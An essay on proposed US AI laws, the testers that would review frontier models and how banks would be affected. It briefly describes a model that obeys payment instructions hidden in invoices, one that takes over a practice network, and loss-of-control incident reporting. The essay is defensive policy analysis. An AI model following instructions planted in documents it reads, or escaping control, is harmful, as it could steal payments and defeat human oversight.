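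The American AI Security Act allows the developer to deploy its model if the government does not finish the required review in time. American law already applies a similar rule to clearing houses when they give notice of a major change. The rule prevents an agency from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it makes the value of the review depend on the agency's capacity to finish it.

Suppose the NSA had three teams that each took 30 days to examine a model. They could finish six models within the 60-day limit. If eight arrived in the same week, two would go on sale unexamined, and a developer with something to hide would have a reason to submit when the queue was long. Refusing every unexamined model would protect the public better, but it would let a hostile or underfunded agency keep new models off the market.

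A rule for finance could use both defaults. After 60 days without a result, the developer could sell to the public, while the listed institutions would keep waiting. Complaints from some of the country's biggest companies would keep pressure on the agency, but nobody would connect an unexamined model to a clearing house because the agency had missed its deadline. But the large banks would fall further behind whenever the agency was slow.

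### Money, staff and secrets

CAISI has about $15 million a year, as Sexton noted in arguing for at least $100 million. If six developers each submitted a new model or major update every two months, CAISI would have to do 36 reviews a year, with about $417,000 for each. UK AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview on one practice network would have cost up to $125,000 at list prices. Three such exercises at that price would use 90% of a review's budget before staff pay, unless developers gave CAISI free access. If each review occupied a team for 30 days, CAISI would need three teams working every day of the year.

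CAISI also lacks stable leadership. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A strict rule against hiring former employees of the AI laboratories protects an agency's independence but excludes many of the people who know how to test these models.

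The FRONTIER Act would move most of the testing out of government but would still need a capable office to supervise the testers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the new office's duties, including licensing the verifiers, reviewing every incident report and advising the secretary on emergency orders. The office would have 180 days to write the main rules. The largest developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, so a law passed in mid-2027 would not have its full effect until mid-2028.

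Gottheimer argues that outside groups lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. He has a point about clearances, because a tester who cannot see intelligence about how foreign hackers work may miss the attacks that matter most. But the NSA has its own conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. The NSA also has no particular knowledge of how a bank manages its cash.

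*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests a compromise. People outside government would write and run the tests, and a small group with clearances would use intelligence to improve them. All three authors have worked on such questions, and Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer. They add that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, which is a drawback of any central tester.

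### Who pays the tester

Industry funding would easily solve the budget problem. Six developers large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would together spend at least $20 billion a year on AI, so Sexton's $100 million would be at most 0.5% of that. The worry is that industry funding would make the tester less independent.

FINRA's record partly supports that worry. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. A consultancy that works with lawyers in securities cases identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The consultancy's clients may gain from criticism of brokers, and a cautious first year does not prove that FINRA was protecting its members.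 Still, the pattern is what critics of industry funding would expect.

Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Issuers did not have to pay for a particular grade, because an agency that gave low grades could lose the next contract. Anthropic's ban on payments that depend on the outcome would leave this incentive in place, because a laboratory could hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

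The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring a verifier to show that it is independent of the industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. A lenient verifier would therefore risk losing its licence, though the developer would still choose which verifier to hire.

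The simplest remedy would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for the regulator to assign the tester, so that a harsh report would not lose the tester business. Nguyen and colleagues would also use industry money for shared testing equipment, but only money from neutral sources for the standards. They would tie funding to access so that a laboratory could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had the more basic complaint that Hassabis's plan needed a clear timetable for becoming compulsory.

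### What a rule for banks would have to add

None of the seven designs guarantees a financial supervisor a role. The reported Treasury plan comes closest, since the SEC would oversee the new body. But the SEC supervises securities markets, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC know more about how banks make payments. Supervisors could supply realistic tasks for the tests and tell the tester how many institutions already use a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department form expert panels on particular risks to advise on licensing verifiers, one of which could cover financial infrastructure. Supervisors should probably not have the deciding vote, because they also want their banks to stay competitive and may be reluctant to delay a product that foreign rivals can use.

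An American list could begin with the eight American banks on the FSB's list and the eight payment and clearing systems that the Federal Reserve lists as designated. Starting with those 16 would let lawmakers avoid a long argument about definitions. Supervisors could then add institutions when enough of them came to share one model. The law would also need to cover subsidiaries, so that a bank could not buy an untested model through its leasing company.

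Software vendors are harder to deal with. The FRONTIER Act treats making a model available for combination with other software as deployment, so the developer's duties would apply before the vendor's product reached a bank. A condition limited to banks would also have to cover models that banks receive through vendors. The vendor could certify which model and version its product used, and that the version had passed. Some products send each request to whichever model is cheapest at the moment, and their vendors would have to restrict the choice to approved versions to supply a listed bank.

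Both House bills would apply again after a "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It leaves the criteria to regulations. Its examples do not include retraining, although a newer version of Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's practice network twice as often as the first version had a month earlier. A model offered to a bank should get at least a short test whenever it has new weights, new tools or weaker safeguards. The regulations would also need to limit the total change allowed since the last full review, or a developer could avoid another one by dividing a large update into small ones.

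Security repairs, however, should reach banks before the tester examines them. If a developer discovers that strangers can take control of its model, a bank should receive the repair that day.

Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's process and its continuous monitoring than a single version, which will soon be out of date. This would suit a product that changes every few weeks. But a bank would know only that the developer usually tests its models well, and a bank connecting a particular version to its payments has reason to want evidence about that version. A regulator could combine the two approaches by reviewing major versions and letting developers with a certified process release minor updates to banks without a new review.

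Banks would also need to be told some of what the test found. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details of dangerous abilities. None of these quite suits a bank, which has little use for the exact steps of an attack but cannot design controls from a rating alone. A short notice could be very useful if it gave the model version, the tools and token budget used in the test, any conditions of use, and whether the reviewers had finished or run out of time. The bank's supervisor could see the confidential findings and require extra controls without explaining every reason.

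HSBC and JPMorgan both operate in London and New York, and neither would want to wait for two reviews of the same model. The British and American testers could accept each other's results on a shared set of tests and add only what their own law required. Kahn points out that many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions in a similar way. But the testers may be unable to share classified findings, and developers would choose the most lenient tester if every result counted equally everywhere. Each country would therefore have to consider the foreign tester's access and methods before accepting its results. Nguyen and colleagues think allied governments should have seats on the American body from the start, since they are unlikely to trust a purely American body funded by the industry.

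### When a model already in use fails

Withdrawing a model from banks is much harder than refusing it beforehand. US export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A bank that had relied on either model for payments would have needed a substitute for 19 days.

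The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent, but Trahan's summary includes no such notice for customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Ted Lieu, takes more account of customers. Along with suspension and shutdown, it lists moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology, and it notes that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

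An earlier version of the model is the most practical fallback for a bank because its staff already know how to use it and its software already works with it. The developer would have to keep that version running, and the law could require this for as long as a listed institution used its successor. The earlier version would not help if it had the same flaw. Supervisors would then have to decide whether the flaw was worse than the interruption from withdrawing the model, and they might let banks withdraw it from payments first and from less important work later.

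They can do this only if they hear about the problem. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of the FRONTIER Act's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm to anyone. A developer would have to report a harmless loss of control, for example. But the reports would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who asked for them. A rule for banks would need to add financial supervisors to the recipients.

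### One update under two laws

Suppose a developer finishes an update that lets its model work on its own for longer and operate a web browser. A large bank wants the new version for an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. The bank needs 21 days to test its own system and begins when the update goes on sale. Assume the update counts as a substantial modification under both the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act, and the developer is big enough to need a verifier. The dates that follow are invented, but the legal time limits are real.

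If nothing is wrong, the NSA takes its 30 days, makes no recommendations, and the bank starts using the update on day 51. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes a report on the model's abilities and risks and releases the update at once, so the bank is using it by day 21. The NSA's review therefore keeps the bank on the old version for 30 more days.

Now suppose the update can break into a weakly defended company network. The NSA needs its extension and on day 50 recommends a stronger filter. The developer takes five days to add it, and the bank has the safer version in use on day 76. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier may discover the same ability on day 40, after the bank has used the update for nearly three weeks. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it has to alert the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order on day 45 could then suspend the update until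 day 90, unless the developer fixed it sooner, and the bank would have to go back to the old version in a hurry. If the verifier thinks the ability is serious but sees no imminent danger, there is no ground for an emergency order, and the bank may never hear of the finding.

| What happens | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The update is sound | In use on day 51 | In use on day 21 |
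| It can attack company networks | Fixed before release, in use on day 76 | In use on day 21, perhaps suspended on day 45 |
| The reviewers fall behind | Released unexamined on day 60, in use on day 81 | In use on day 21, with the assessment still under way |
| It obeys payment instructions hidden in invoices | Outside the main aims of the review | Probably below the threshold for an order |

The bank is worst informed when the NSA has not finished its review after 60 days. The update then goes on sale, and the bank, having waited for a government review, may reasonably suppose that the model passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bank at least knows that no official has approved the version it is buying.

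Obeying hidden instructions is the fault most likely to cost this bank money, and neither law is designed to catch it. The NSA would test whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, and the verifier would look for harm on a larger scale than a few stolen payments, even if the same trick worked at 20 other banks. Catching the fault would therefore depend on the bank's own 21 days of testing. A condition written for financial institutions could require the official tester to give the model a stack of doctored invoices, count how many it obeyed, and report the figure to every bank on the list before any of them connected the agent to its payments.
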